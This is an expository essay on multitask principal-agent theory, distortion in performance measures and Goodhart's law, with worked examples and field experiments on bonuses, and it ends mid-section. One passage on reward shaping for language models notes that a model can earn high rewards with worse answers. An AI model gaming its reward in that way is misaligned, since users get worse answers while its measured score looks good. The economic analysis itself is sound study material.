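# Multitask incentive theory and what outcome-based pay reveals about an agent's motives

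## Principals, agents and pay by results

Principal–agent theory is the branch of economics that studies work one party does for another under imperfect observation. The principal wants the work done and judges it, while the agent, which may be a person, a firm or an AI system, does the work. Ross gave an early formal statement in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), which says an agency relationship arises when one party acts for another "in a particular domain of decision problems". By that definition nearly every contract involves some agency, and Ross included relations between state and governed as well as between employer and employee.

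Much of the theory concerns outcome-based pay, which depends on a measured result rather than on observed work. Multitask incentive theory covers jobs where the measure captures only part of what the principal cares about. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published its best-known version in 1991. Economists developed these models to explain and improve contracts. A separate question is whether the principal can infer from a good result why the agent produced it. This question now matters in practice because companies train AI systems on measured results and have begun to charge for them according to results.

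### A contractor on a deadline

A homeowner hires a contractor to rebuild the back half of her house and offers him extra money for every day he finishes ahead of schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used almost exactly this case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The owner can easily measure when the contractor finishes, but she has no comparable measure of his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice, and she cannot see the work behind the plaster once it is up. Commercial builders routinely sign on-time clauses, but these clauses are uncommon in home remodeling, even though delays there are frequent and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom found this puzzling, and their multitask model offers an explanation.

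The owner faces a problem of hidden type while she is comparing bids, because she cannot see how able or honest each contractor is. Once the work has begun, she also faces a problem of hidden action, because she cannot see what the contractor does, for instance whether he seals the window frames or only fills the gaps that show.

The older names for these problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from insurance. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, thought they fitted only special cases and preferred "hidden action" and "hidden information". Hidden information is a little broader than hidden type because it includes anything the agent has observed and the principal has not, such as rot that the contractor finds in a beam. Levinthal, in *A Survey of Agency Models of Organizations*, described adverse selection more narrowly, as uncertainty about a characteristic of an individual,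 which is what "hidden type" means.

According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain-language account of contract theory, the principal-agent problem arises only when the parties' interests conflict and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. If a contractor always acted in both parties' interest, the owner could pay a fixed price without a bonus. She also would not need a bonus if she could watch all the work, because she could write the requirements into the contract and withhold payment for anything less.

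### The one-task model

Suppose for the moment that speed is all the owner wants. Let e stand for the contractor's effort, counted in days saved. She does not see e. She sees a measure

x = e + ε

where ε is noise, random error that the contractor's choices do not affect: a wet month, a late permit, a truck that breaks down. The noise averages zero and has variance σ². She pays him

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed sum and α is the incentive strength, the amount by which pay rises when the measure rises by one unit.

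Effort costs the contractor c(e), and each further day costs him more than the last. He is also risk-averse, meaning that he would rather have a sure sum than a gamble with the same average. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, worked with the contract's certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum the agent would accept in place of the contract. With the cost of effort written in, it is

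αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

where r measures how much he dislikes risk. The last term is the risk premium. Because α enters it squared, doubling the incentive quadruples the premium. The contractor then picks the effort at which one more day costs him exactly what it earns, c′(e) = α.

Let each unit of x be worth one unit of money to the owner. On average she keeps (1 − α)e − β. Add the two positions together and β drops out, since it only moves money from one side to the other. What remains is the total gain from the job:

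e − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

Raising α a little draws out 1/c″ more effort, where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort climbs. Each unit of that extra effort is worth 1 − α more than it costs. The rise in α also adds rασ² to the risk premium. The best incentive strength balances these effects:

α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

The incentive should be weaker when the agent is more risk-averse, the measure is noisier, or effort responds less to pay.

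An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A day saved is worth $1,000 to the owner, saving e days costs the contractor e²/20 thousand dollars, chance delays have a standard deviation of five days, and r is 0.4 per thousand dollars. The formula gives α* = ½, or $500 a day. The contractor then saves five days on average, worth $5,000. His effort costs $1,250 and the risk another $1,250, which leaves $2,500 for the two to divide. If the owner instead offers the full $1,000 a day, the contractor saves ten days on average, worth $10,000, but the effort and the risk cost $5,000 each, which cancels the whole gain. The contractor will not sign unless the price covers his risk, so, as Holmström noted, the principal ultimately bears the burden of the extra risk and effort.

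If the contractor did not mind risk, r would be zero and the best α would be one. He would collect the full value of every day saved and accept a lower fixed sum in return. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a survey for the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, calls this arrangement a franchise contract. The arrangement also requires an agent with enough money to get through bad years, which few home contractors have.

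A linear contract pays the same amount for each day saved, so the reward for saving another day stays constant. With one large bonus for finishing by June 1, a contractor who is sure of making the date can coast, and one who has already missed it has no further bonus to work for. Holmström described salespeople who, near the end of a month, push orders into the next one for the same reason. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a linear contract is the best one when the agent adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results accumulate, given a particular form of risk aversion and noise of constant variance. Under other conditions, it can earn the principal less than another contract would. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give an example with three actions and three outcomes in which the best linear contract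 earns the principal 3 and the best contract of any shape earns 3.5.

The owner might also want to base pay on something besides the completion date. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) proved what is now called the informativeness principle, that a further signal belongs in the contract if and only if it adds information about the agent's action beyond what the existing measures give. The owner and the agent can both gain from using such a signal, however noisy it is.

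A rainfall record qualifies even though the contractor can't control the rain, because it helps the owner tell slow work from wet weather. Holmstrom's own example was a machine repairman whose pay depends on how long the machine runs before it fails. If the principal can find out which part broke, the repairman should get more for the same running time when that part was not in his care. The principle doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, so a signal that qualifies may still be too expensive to collect.

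### What a result can be used for

The contractor finishes on May 22, ten days early. The owner can put that fact to three uses.

A measured result, such as the contractor's early finish, has three uses. The first is to motivate the agent. The promise of payment changed how the contractor worked, and the finish date now determines what the owner owes him. The second is to choose among agents. A neighbor who hires the contractor because he finished early is practicing outcome-based selection, which means keeping, copying or buying the agents with the best measured results. The third is to infer what the agent wants. The owner may treat the early finish as evidence when deciding whether to leave him the keys while she is abroad.

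In practice, a single pay scheme often both motivates workers and selects them. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44 percent when an auto glass company moved its workers from fixed pay to piece rates. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributed about half of the gain to the average worker's response to incentives and the other half to selection, as more productive people chose to work there. Still, a contract suited to motivating workers can look very different from one suited to selecting them.

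Lazear's *Output-Based Pay* (2003) imagines an outside manager urging a pajama manufacturer to enter the lingerie business. The firm offers him a fixed sum plus a share b of the profit. If the firm wants a manager who does not mind risk to work as hard as an owner would, b must be one. If it only wants to stop him from promoting a venture that he knows will lose money, it can set the fixed sum equal to what he could earn elsewhere and choose any b above zero, however small. He will then take the job only when he expects a profit, so his acceptance is good evidence about the lingerie market, though not about what else he might do with a senior post at the firm.

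Most of the theory concerns motivating agents and choosing among them. In the basic hidden-action model, the principal has nothing to learn about what the agent wants, because Holmström assumes that the two parties know each other's utility functions before they sign. The principal cannot see effort, but she can work out what effort a given contract will produce. The best contract has the form of a statistical test, paying more for results that are likelier under hard work and less for results that are likelier under slack work. Holmström pointed out that this is odd, because the principal already knows that the agent will work hard under that contract, so there is "nothing to infer" from the result.

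In some economic models, a principal learns from results. In the career-concerns models that Holmström described, employers gradually learn from past performance how valuable an employee is, which mainly means how productive, and the employee works harder to impress them. In Arrow's examples of hidden information, the unknown is an insured person's risk of dying young, a customer's demand for a utility's service or a worker's wage rate. All of these affect what a deal is worth to the principal, but none is a motive in the sense that matters to an owner handing over her keys.

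This was an acknowledged choice of scope. The Academy's survey deals mainly with "rational and selfish materialists", though it notes that economists have extended the same framework to agents with non-material motivations. Arrow remarked that a physician's sense of professional responsibility rests largely on ethics learned in training and on reputation, and that agency models of the time left both out.

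### The same house on the same day

An agent's motive is what the agent would still pursue if pay and scrutiny changed. Agents with different motives can therefore behave the same way under the present contract. For example, two contractors may both insulate a wall properly when an inspection is due, even if only one of them would do so without an inspection.

Economists have allowed for motive in this sense, but only a little. Most economists who model a single task assume that an agent does nothing without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained that this assumption is harmless when there is only one task, because the work an agent would do anyway doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks, that work can matter a good deal, so they assumed that a worker may take pleasure in working up to some limit, and that within the limit he will divide his time as the principal prefers.

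Suppose two contractors, Novak and Pell, build identical houses from the same plans for different owners. Both finish on May 22, both houses pass inspection, and both contractors collect the same bonus.

Novak finished early by ordering the windows early, booking the electrician before the plasterer and keeping the crew on one job at a time. He handed back the keys on the last day. He showed directed competence, which is skill used for the assigned task and within its limits. Pell planned just as well, but he also opened a line of credit at the lumber yard in the owner's name, kept a copy of the gate code, and laid out the wiring so that nobody else could easily service it. Pell has an acquisitive goal, a motive to gain money, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs. He was glad to finish early because doing so earns an owner's trust and a referral to a larger house.

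Pell and Novak both want the bonus, as every agent in the one-task model does, and Pell is not the shirker that hidden-action models usually describe. The two men differ in what they would do under other arrangements. On a flat fee, Novak may well slow down, but he would still seal the window frames and return the keys. Pell would lose his reason to hurry but keep his reason to copy the gate code. If both owners went abroad for a month, Novak would work much as before, while Pell would start to draw on the credit. Real contractors are rarely so pure, and a large enough opening might tempt a man like Novak. But x and w are the same for both men, and a higher α would make both finish sooner without stopping Pell from keeping the gate code.

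## Why pay for one task can spoil another

A higher α can do harm that the one-task model leaves out, even with a contractor like Novak, who wants only his fee from the owner. The bonus rewards only an early finish, so raising it can take hours away from his work on the window frames.

Holmstrom and Milgrom began with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Advocates expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, either side can be right, depending on how the tasks compete for the teacher's effort.

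### A model with several tasks

The one-task model has a single effort, e. Holmstrom and Milgrom replace it with a list of efforts, t = (t1, …, tn), with one entry for each task or each aspect of a task. The agent chooses the whole list at once. It costs him C(t) and brings the principal an expected benefit B(t), which she may be unable to observe. What she sees is a set of signals

x = μ(t) + ε

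where μ describes how the efforts move the signals on average and ε is noise. There can be fewer signals than tasks, and a single signal can respond to several tasks. Pay is linear again, with a separate rate for each signal:

w = α1x1 + … + αkxk + β

As before, β drops out. The best contract maximizes the total gain, which is B(t) − C(t) minus a risk premium of ½r times the variance of the agent's pay.

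The principal sets the rates, and the agent then picks the efforts that suit him best. If each signal tracks one task and he puts some effort into all of them, he pushes each task to the point where

αi = Ci

Here Ci is the marginal cost of task i, meaning the added burden on him of a little more effort on it. The one-task model had the same condition, c′(e) = α, but now Ci can also depend on his effort on the other tasks. A contractor who has spent ten hours working to meet the schedule finds an eleventh hour, spent on the window frames, harder than if it had been his first. Changing the rate for one task can therefore change his effort on every task.

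If the tasks do not affect each other's costs and their noise is independent, the principal can set each rate separately, at αi = Bi / (1 + rσi²Cii). Here Bi is the marginal benefit of effort on task i, and Cii is the rate at which the marginal cost of that effort rises. This is the one-task formula with Bi instead of 1 in the numerator.

### One task measured and one not

Suppose a teacher has two tasks. Task 1 is teaching basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, so x = t1 + ε. Task 2 is teaching higher-order thinking, which the school cannot measure at all. The school pays α for each unit of x and nothing for task 2, so the teacher's two conditions are

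C1 = α and C2 = 0

The teacher spends time on basic skills until the burden of teaching a little more would equal the extra pay, but she spends time on thinking skills only until teaching more would start to be a burden.

If the school now raises α slightly, the teacher increases t1, and each added unit changes the marginal cost of task 2 by C12. She changes t2 by −C12/C22 for each of those units to bring C2 back to zero. If C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes and she cuts back on thinking skills. If C12 is negative, they are complements and she does more of both. With this adjustment, the marginal cost of task 1 rises at the rate C11 − C12²/C22, so a unit increase in α raises t1 by 1/(C11 − C12²/C22) units.

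Each of those units brings the school B1 and costs the teacher α. It also removes C12/C22 units of the other task, each worth B2 to the school. The cut in t2 neither costs nor saves the teacher anything at the margin, because C2 is zero. Finally, a higher α adds to the risk premium at the rate rσ²α. At the best α the gain just covers the added risk:

(B1 − B2·C12/C22 − α) / (C11 − C12²/C22) = rσ²α

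Solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured effort after subtracting the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator is the correction for risk from the one-task model, adjusted because the teacher can now shift effort between tasks. These invented cases all set C11, C22 and B1 equal to one:

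| Value of the unmeasured task (B2) | Interaction in cost (C12) | Risk and noise (rσ²) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When the tasks don't interact, the best rate is the one-task rate of 0.50. Moderate competition between them lowers it to 0.29, and an equally strong complementarity raises it to 0.86. In the last two rows, the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, and each unit of test teaching displaces half a unit of the unmeasured task. The school gains nothing on balance from more test teaching, so it should pay nothing for scores. This would be true even if the test were perfectly accurate, because it would still leave out the unmeasured task.

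In the second row, a school that overlooked thinking skills, the unmeasured task, would set α at 0.57. If costs are quadratic and benefits linear, that is twice the best rate, and it leaves the school and teacher together no better off than under a fixed salary. At α = 1 they would be worse off.

If B2 rises above 2 in the last two rows, the formula gives a negative rate, and the school would have to pay more for lower scores. A teacher who can lower scores without effort would then do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that with such an agent the best rate can be zero over a range of cases, even when the measure is perfectly reliable.

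The interaction that matters is between the agent's efforts, so the school has to know whether teaching one thing makes it harder for the teacher to teach the other. Basic skills may well make creative thinking more valuable to a pupil, and that can affect the sizes of B1 and B2, but it adds no separate term to the formula.

The formula also requires that C2 = 0 at a positive t2, which means that the teacher would teach some thinking skills for no extra money. If she disliked every minute of that teaching, t2 would be zero from the start, and a bonus for test scores could not reduce it.

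### Why the remodeler gets a fixed price

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for the home contractor. They assume that his cost, C(t1 + t2), depends only on the total attention he gives the job, however he divides it. Here t1 is the attention he gives to speed, which the owner can measure, and t2 is the attention he gives to doing the rest of the job carefully, which she can't. Because he takes some pleasure in work, his cost is lowest at a total t̄ above zero. More of either kind of attention helps the owner, but a job done without any care is worthless to her however early it ends, so her benefit B(t1, 0) = 0.

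Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract under these assumptions pays a fixed wage (α = 0), even if the contractor is risk neutral. The proof compares three cases.

If α is zero, the contractor works t̄ hours and does not mind how he divides them, so the owner asks for the division she values most. The total gain is the value of the resulting job, which is positive, minus C(t̄).

If α is positive, an hour on speed is as hard for him as an hour on care, but only speed raises his pay, so he spends every hour on speed and the job is worth nothing. His cost is at least C(t̄), its minimum, and if he is risk-averse there is also a risk premium. The total gain is therefore lower than under the fixed wage by at least the full value the job had under that wage.

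If α is negative, he loses money by finishing early, so he spends no time on speed and at most t̄ hours on care. The owner could have asked for t̄ hours of care under a fixed wage, so this contract can't do better than a fixed wage.

None of these steps relies on risk aversion. In the one-task model, a contractor who did not mind risk should receive the full value of each day saved. Here, the completion date reflects only part of the job's value and the owner has no measure of the rest, so she cannot tie his pay to the job's full value.

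The result is extreme because hours on the two tasks are perfect substitutes in this model, so even a bonus of one cent a day would end all care. With a more general cost function, the agent shifts only some effort to the rewarded task, as in the teacher's case, and the best contract can still include some incentive pay.

A less obvious assumption is that a contractor on a fixed wage is, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's words, "indifferent and willing to follow the principal's preference". The fixed wage works because it gives him no reason to favor one task over another, so he does what the owner asks. This describes Novak well enough, but Pell has his own plans for the wiring, and a fixed wage would not make him drop them.

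Given that premise, the proposition explains why home remodeling contracts lack on-time clauses. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check quality, which lets them reward speed without losing much else. Holmstrom and Milgrom conceded another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design partway through, and this would void a deadline clause. They applied the proposition to manufacturing too, where piece rates are relatively rare and firms that use them usually monitor quality carefully.

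### Ownership, limits and job design

A principal who cannot pay for a task can still encourage it by making the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom study three ways to do this besides lowering the bonus.

A firm can reduce this problem by changing who owns the equipment. Imagine a driver who makes deliveries, which the firm can count, and looks after a van, whose wear nobody can measure well. If the firm owns the van, paying him per delivery gives him a reason to neglect it, so the best contract is a fixed wage as long as both tasks matter enough. If he owns the van, he bears the loss from wear and may be too careful with it, so the firm should pay him for deliveries. He also takes on the risk in both his delivery income and the van's resale value. The more he dislikes risk, or the less predictable either amount is, the stronger the case for employing him and having the firm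 own the van.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, which at the time owned about 30 percent of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronic components firms, which found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives was how hard the firm found it to measure an individual's sales.

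The principal can also restrict what else the agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than ration it, as with personal phone calls in an office. In their model, the agent's total working time depends on α and not on which activities are permitted, so each hour of private business takes an hour from the principal's work.

Whether a ban on outside work is worthwhile depends on how much the owner pays for progress on her job. Suppose an hour of the contractor's work is worth $60 to her, and spending t hours a week quoting for other customers is worth 100t − 10t² dollars to him. If she pays him $10 for each hour's progress, he quotes until another hour would bring in only $10, which happens at 4.5 hours. Those hours earn him $247.50 but cost her $270 of work, so the two are better off together with a ban. If she pays him $40, he stops after three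 hours, which earn him $210 and cost her $180, so a ban would leave them worse off together.

The general result is that an agent with stronger incentives should have more freedom. A salesperson on commission can safely run errands during the day, whereas an official on a fixed salary needs rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom saw bureaucracies' rigid rules as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also used this argument to explain the sales-force evidence, since a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling rival products. That evidence fits both explanations, so it cannot distinguish between them.

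In this model, private business harms the principal only by taking up the agent's time. Pell's copy of the gate code would harm the owner even if making it took no time, so she would have reason to forbid it no matter how strong his incentives were.

The third method is to divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. Paying a worker for a task exposes that worker to the noise in measuring it, so if two people are responsible for the same task, the principal pays for the same risk twice. Each task should therefore have one person in charge. The principal should then sort the tasks by how well she can measure them, giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to the other, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. A school might have one teacher drill arithmetic for a bonus while a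 colleague on a fixed salary teaches essay writing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom called this analysis a first pass. It assumes that the principal can group tasks in any way she likes and that the noise in one task is unrelated to the noise in another. The first assumption often fails because the measured and unmeasured parts of a job are aspects of the same action. The homeowner, for example, cannot hire one person to install the windows quickly and another to install them well.

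### Hidden inspectors in five factories

The model predicts that a bonus for a measured task will pull effort away from an unmeasured one when the two compete. This is hard to test because a researcher has to measure work that the principal does not, and workers who know about the researcher's measure may behave differently.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, used secret inspections to get around the problem. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers did jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clock modules. The firms recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked the quality of at most 5 percent of units and did not trace faulty ones to the workers who made them. The researchers hired inspectors to examine every unit, out of the workers' sight, and note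 who had made it.

After a baseline period, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received one that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonus was roughly 40 percent of base pay. Workers produced 16.2 percent more under the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone, but their defect rate rose by 72.4 percent.

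That second figure looks large because defects were rare to begin with. The average defect rate, as a share of the mistakes a worker could have made, was 0.9 percent at baseline, 1.2 percent with the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. Output rose enough that production net of defects still increased. The firms might have been happy with the trade, depending on what a faulty alarm costs them.

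The effect also depended on how the workers were normally paid. Workers on a flat hourly wage raised output by 29.0 percent and nearly doubled their defect rate. Workers already on piece rates raised output by only 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in the journal version of the same title, again found a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay. The researchers speculated that piece-rate workers were already near their maximum output. Base pay varied by factory and the researchers did not assign it at random, so other differences between the factories could have played a part.

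The encouraging letter raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline. In comparisons of each worker's own results over time, it did not significantly raise the defect rate. So these workers could produce somewhat more without making more mistakes, but quality clearly fell when they were paid extra for extra units.

### Bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India

The dispute over test-based pay, which Holmstrom and Milgrom used as their example, has also led to field experiments, whose results fit the prediction less neatly. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a program that a Dutch charity ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. Fifty schools, chosen at random from 100, could win prizes for their teachers if pupils did well on government exams. The prizes ranged from bed linens to a suit and were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. The scoring formula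 gave very low marks to any enrolled pupil who missed the exam, so that teachers would not push weak pupils out.

By the second year, schools in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula, enough to move a typical pupil up by about nine percentile points. About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils sitting the exam. The share who took it rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate did not change, so the extra candidates were already enrolled. On a separate exam with no link to the prizes, the estimated gain in the second year was close to zero, though Glewwe and colleagues cautioned that their estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between the two exams.

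The teachers' behavior is consistent with a narrow response to the prizes. Schools in the program held more test-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers missed about a fifth of school days, as they had before. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were assigning more homework because of the program, but pupils' reports of homework did not differ from those in the comparison schools. The gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended.

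Yet Glewwe and colleagues found no measurable harm to the unrewarded parts of the job. If test preparation had displaced ordinary teaching, attendance, homework or scores on the exam not linked to rewards should have fallen, and none did. The program produced a narrow improvement without an obvious loss elsewhere, which is disappointing but less harmful than opponents of test-based pay expected.

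In an experiment with teacher bonuses in India, the unrewarded work improved. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 300 rural government schools in the state of Andhra Pradesh to three equal groups. Teachers in the first group could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' gains in mathematics and language, teachers in the second could earn one based on the average gain across their school, and teachers in the third received no bonus. The average bonus was designed to be about 3 percent of a year's salary.

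After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which carried no bonus. They did better both on textbook exercises and on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way, so drilling is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman then looked at where the gains in science and social studies came from. Once they accounted for how much each pupil had improved in mathematics and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference. The teachers had apparently done nothing special for the unpaid subjects. Their pupils had become better at reading and arithmetic, which helped them in science and social studies.

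B1 was larger than the paid subjects alone would suggest, because an hour of language teaching also produced some learning in social studies. In the model, this does not require C12 to be negative, so teaching science need not have become any easier for the teacher.

### When unmeasured work suffers

A bonus can only displace work the agent was already doing. Muralidharan and Sundararaman make this point with what they call an effort norm, the amount of work teachers do without any bonus. When the norm is low, the benefit of more total effort is more likely to outweigh the harm from dividing it worse. An earlier survey they cite found that a quarter of Indian primary school teachers were absent on any given day and less than half of all teachers were teaching. Teachers in the bonus schools were no more likely to show up, but more of them reported giving extra classes after hours and setting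 practice tests. Much of this effort probably used slack time, so it did not have to displace science lessons. A bonus could displace more good teaching in a school where teachers already fill the day with good lessons.

The harm is also smaller when the rewarded work resembles good work in general. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that Indian schools put so much weight on exams that preparing for a test may differ little from ordinary good teaching. They also designed the bonus to discourage the obvious tricks. It rewarded the average gain across all pupils, so teachers had little to gain from ignoring the weakest, and outside teams ran the tests. The Kenyan program also had safeguards, but teachers still found an easy way to raise their score under the formula by persuading more pupils to sit the exam.

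The trade-off may depend most on whether anyone can see the unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found weak or no evidence of a trade-off, and that in most of them the agents knew someone was also observing the unrewarded work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could see the quality. The auto glass installers in Lazear's study had to redo any faulty windshield at their own cost. When Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid academic referees to meet a deadline, the referees worked faster and the quality of their signed advice to the editor did not decline, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

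Hong and colleagues therefore advise principals who can't pay for every part of a job to at least observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps to publish what they find. Managers in the Fujian factories could not have seen the problem in their own records, which tracked each worker's output but not each worker's defects. For workers on flat pay, they would have seen a large rise in output but no sign of the resulting drop in quality.

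## When a performance measure differs from what the principal wants

The count of finished units in Fujian did not include defects, so a more careful count would not have helped the managers. Their problem was distortion, the gap between the actions that raise a measure and the actions that benefit the principal. Averaging over more months reduces noise but not distortion, because the agent keeps choosing the same actions.

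Economists separated the two problems soon after Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper. George Baker published a model of distorted measures in 1992, Feltham and Xie analyzed contracts with several tasks and measures in 1994, and Baker expressed the result geometrically in 2000 and 2002. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, summarized the argument and described some cases. In one, Sears paid mechanics in its auto-repair shops based on the profit from repairs customers authorized. The mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the shops across the state, and Sears dropped the pay plan in 1992.

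### The angle between value and measure

Suppose an agent can take several actions, and write the amounts as a list, a = (a1, a2, …). Each unit of action i adds fi to the value of the work and gi to the measure:

V = f·a and x = g·a + ε

Here f·a means f1a1 + f2a2 + …, and g·a is defined the same way. The agent's cost is ½|a|², half the sum of the squared amounts, so each action gets harder as he does more of it, but doing one does not make another harder. This rules out the competition for effort that produced the results about teachers, so any loss must come from the measure itself.

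Pay is αx + β, as before. One more unit of action i earns the agent αgi and costs him ai, so he chooses ai = αgi. The measure alone fixes the proportions in which he takes the actions, and α affects only how much he does. Leaving risk aside, the total gain from the job is

α(f·g) − ½α²|g|²

and the best incentive strength is

α* = f·g / |g|²

With that α the gain comes to (f·g)² / 2|g|². If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would choose a = f and the gain would be ½|f|². Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible surplus that the principal and agent achieve together:

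(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g when both are drawn as arrows from the same point. If the arrows point the same way, the parties lose nothing. At 45 degrees they lose half, and at a right angle the measure is useless. The length of g has no effect on the share, since a measure in cents rather than dollars only needs a smaller α.

Gaming can greatly reduce the surplus a contract produces. In an invented repair shop, for example, mechanics can do sound repairs, give honest advice, or pad the bill. Repairs and advice are each worth 1 per unit to the firm, and padding is worth nothing, so f = (1, 1, 0). The shop measures billed profit, which rises by 1 with a unit of repairs, does not respond to advice, and rises by 2 with a unit of padding, so g = (1, 0, 2). Then f·g = 1, |g|² = 5, and the best α is 0.2. A mechanic on that contract does 0.2 units of repairs,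 no advice, and 0.4 units of padding. The repairs are worth 0.2 and his effort costs 0.1, which leaves a gain of 0.1. The ideal contract would yield 1, so this one produces only 10 percent of the possible surplus.

If padding were impossible, f would be (1, 1) and g would be (1, 0). The best α would rise to 1, and the shop would keep 50 percent of the surplus even though it paid nothing for advice. The mechanic's opportunity to pad bills reduces that share by 40 percentage points, partly because his pay must cover the effort of padding and partly because the shop has to hold the commission down. An owner who overlooked the padding and set α at 1 would get one unit of repairs, worth 1, from effort that cost 2.5. When padding is possible, any rate above 0.4 leaves the parties worse off than no commission.

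### Why noise and correlation are poor guides

A risk-averse agent adds a second source of loss. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, split the achieved share into two factors:

cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²)

The first factor depends only on distortion and the second on noise. If rσ² is 5 in the repair shop, the second factor is one half and the share falls from 10 to 5 percent. The owner could bring the share back toward 10 percent, but never above it, by measuring over a longer period.

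A measure that has closely tracked value in the past may still be a poor basis for pay, as Gibbons, following Baker, explained. A division's earnings and its firm's stock price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager paid on earnings will neglect work whose benefits come later. Past records can also mislead because they were produced under a different pay scheme. Mechanics on a salary have little reason to pad bills, so profit in the shop's old accounts may follow good repairs almost perfectly, even if it would not once the mechanics were paid on profit.

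A second measure can help even if it is useless alone. Suppose the repair shop can audit for padding. A bonus based only on the audit result would produce no repairs. But if the shop pays 1 for each unit of billed profit and deducts 2 for each unit of padding, the two effects of padding on pay cancel, and the achieved share rises from 10 to 50 percent. Adding a measure of advice could raise it to 100 percent. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) proves more generally that, with a risk-neutral agent, the principal can get the full surplus if any change in the agent's actions that moves one measure also changes value or another measure. But the principal must be able to write all the measures into an enforceable contract, and terms based on customer surveys, for example, are hard to enforce in court.

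The cosine formula also requires that tasks do not interact. In an example from Budde's 2006 paper, the principal cares only about the first of two tasks, but the measure counts both equally. The formula gives a share of one half. But if the tasks are complements, the principal still wants some of the second task because it makes the first easier, and the true share is three quarters.

The agent's own inclinations also matter. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) showed that when social impact is harder to measure than profit, investors who want both may do best to appoint a manager who favors impact more than they do. They can then reward profit strongly without drawing the manager away from impact. The repair shop's owner would benefit similarly from a mechanic who enjoyed giving good advice, but could not identify him from billed profit.

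An AI system's existing tendencies can also work against the developer. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that gives a slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Developers usually adjust a model to earn a higher reward while penalizing it for moving far from its original behavior. With the user's exact values as the reward and a moderate penalty, the model gives the neutral answer only 23 percent of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raises that to 69 percent. The exaggerated reward therefore serves the user better than the accurate one, although Wang and colleagues warn that exaggerating too far can lead the model to earn high rewards with worse answers.

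### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was discussing monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any target. They usually state it as the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, only one of which requires an agent who responds to the measure.

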